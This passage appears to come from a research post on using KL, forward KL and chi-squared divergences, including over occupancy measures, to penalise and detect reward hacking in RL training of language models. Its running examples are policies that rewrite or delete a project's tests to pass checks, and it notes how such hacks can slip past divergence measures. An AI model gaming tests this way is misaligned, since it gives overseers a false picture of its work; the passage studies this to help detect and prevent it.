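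Their measure is the chi-squared divergence, χ². KL averages the logarithm of the ratio between the new and the initial probability, while χ² averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1. χ² is therefore much more sensitive to behaviour that used to be rare. When the test-rewriting exploit reaches 10% of responses, KL is 0.60 nats and χ² is about 100. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, where a policy gained 17 standard deviations of reward at a KL of 0.02 nats, χ² is about one million.

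This sensitivity is what makes a guarantee possible. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from the initial policy's average, and let r be their correlation under that policy. The proxy then equals r times the gold reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the gold reward and has a variance of 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a new policy can shift the average of this remainder by at most √χ². It follows that

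gold gain ≥ (proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √χ²) / r.

Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy reward has risen by 2 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the gold reward must have risen by at least 1 standard deviation. If χ² is 9, the guaranteed rise is only 0.25 standard deviations, and above about 11 there is no guarantee. KL cannot provide such a guarantee, because a policy can have a tiny KL and a very large χ².

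The team also applied the divergence to occupancy measures instead of action probabilities. A policy's occupancy measure is the distribution of situations and actions it encounters over time. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps and can delete a project's tests at the first step. The initial policy does this one time in 1,000, and the trained policy always does. The average KL per action is 0.007 nats, because the two policies have the same action probabilities at the other 999 steps. But nearly all the situations the agent now encounters are ones the initial policy almost never reached, so the KL between occupancy measures is about 6.9 nats.

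Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties based on these measures in four settings: traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and RLHF. In all four, penalties on occupancy measures led to a better true reward than penalties on action probabilities. In some, the team struggled to find a penalty on action probabilities that prevented hacking and still allowed real improvement. χ² penalties were less sensitive to the choice of coefficient than KL penalties and often reached a higher true reward.

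This is decent evidence for χ² as a penalty, but it doesn't show that gold reward follows a regular curve when plotted against χ², which would have to be true for χ² to work as a measure of optimization. χ² is also hard to measure, because the method trains a separate network, called a discriminator, to estimate it. The discriminator's errors would matter most for rare behaviour, where the ratios are largest.

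For long responses, the χ² between whole responses becomes too large to estimate from samples. If log-ratios are normally distributed, it is exp(2K) − 1, where K is the KL in nats. That is about 500 million at 10 nats and about 10⁸⁷ at 100 nats. The logarithm of χ² is then roughly twice the KL, so it adds no information. The occupancy measure also adds nothing for a chatbot that writes one response per prompt, if the whole response counts as a single action. It is more promising for agents that act in an environment over many steps.

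### KL in the opposite direction

KL(π₀ ‖ π) is called forward KL, and the usual direction, KL(π ‖ π₀), is called reverse KL. Forward KL grows quickly when the trained policy stops giving responses that the initial policy gave, so it detects lost coverage.

In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured this loss in RLVR by comparing the share of problems a model solves in a single attempt with the share it solves at least once in k attempts. GRPO without a penalty, DAPO and training with a reverse KL penalty all lowered the score for k attempts relative to the base model. The trained models solved only about 85% of the problems they could solve before training.

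Their method uses forward KL as a training loss. Before training, they sample several answers to each problem from the initial policy and identify the problems it nearly always solves. The loss on these problems is forward KL, estimated from one stored correct response, while the model trains on reward alone for the rest. Li and colleagues report higher scores than GRPO for both one and k attempts, on mathematics and database queries, with models of 7 to 32 billion parameters.

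Because the initial policy is fixed, minimizing forward KL on a stored response is the same as training the model to imitate that response. The result therefore shows that rehearsing old solutions preserves them, but not how well a measured forward KL would predict gold reward.

Huang and colleagues measured KL in both directions and found that stronger penalties reduced reverse KL much more than forward KL. Their use of k3 in the loss made this hard to interpret. But validation scores followed the same pattern with k2, so the failure of the penalty probably wasn't just a side effect of k3.

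Forward KL is convenient to measure because a developer can sample responses from the initial policy once, store them with their probabilities, and then compute only each new checkpoint's probabilities for the same text. Reusing the responses also reduces noise in comparisons between checkpoints.

The main weakness of forward KL is that it counts the loss of bad responses as well as good ones. If the initial policy passes 20% of the time, raising the pass rate to 90% requires a forward KL of at least 1.4 nats. Reaching 99% requires 3.2, and 99.99% requires 6.9. A perfect policy has an infinite forward KL, because it never makes the initial policy's mistakes. Restricting the stored responses to correct ones solves this if the checker is reliable.

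The table compares the three divergences on some simple changes.

| Change in the policy | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exploit rises from 0.01% to 10% of responses | 0.60 | 0.10 | 100 |
| The exploit rises from 0.01% to 50% of responses | 3.9 | 0.69 | 2,500 |
| One of four equally common solution methods rises to 97% | 1.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| A harmless greeting rises from 0.1% to 99% of responses | 6.8 | 4.6 | 980 |

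Relative to the other measures, forward KL is most sensitive to the lost solution methods, and χ² is most sensitive to the exploit. But the harmless greeting has a higher reverse and forward KL than any other change, and a higher χ² than the exploit at 10%.

### KL on the final answer

Computing KL only over final answers excludes changes in wording that don't affect the answer, such as the greeting. It also keeps short and long responses comparable, since a 200-token solution and a 10,000-token one can end in the same answer.

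The two ways to restrict KL to the answer measure different things. One, described earlier, compares how often the two policies give each answer to a problem. The other, which Ye and colleagues plotted, adds up the KL on the answer tokens given the preceding reasoning. If training improves the reasoning and the answer follows from it, the answers change but the answer-token KL stays small.

In their stable runs, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on 500 competition problems rose from 49.2% to 75.0%, which requires a KL between answer distributions of at least 0.14 nats, while their method kept the KL on answer tokens low. A high answer-token KL is a useful warning that the answer no longer follows from the reasoning, but answer-token KL is a poor measure of how much optimization has taken place. The KL between answer distributions is a better candidate, although no one appears to have plotted gold reward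 against it.

Computing KL only on the answer works only if the answer includes everything that matters. In the digit task, correct responses and hacks end in the same two digits, so a KL computed only on the part the checker reads would be the same for both. A KL on the full sequence of digits would separate them.

Programs and essays have no short answer to compare, and two samples are almost never identical. Developers can instead choose a feature, such as whether a program modifies its own tests, and calculate the KL of that feature alone. The exploit that rises from 0.01% to 100% of responses would raise this KL from zero to 9.2 nats, which is easier to notice than 9.2 nats within a total of 400. But developers have to know about the exploit before they can measure it, and that usually means reading a sample of the responses that passed.
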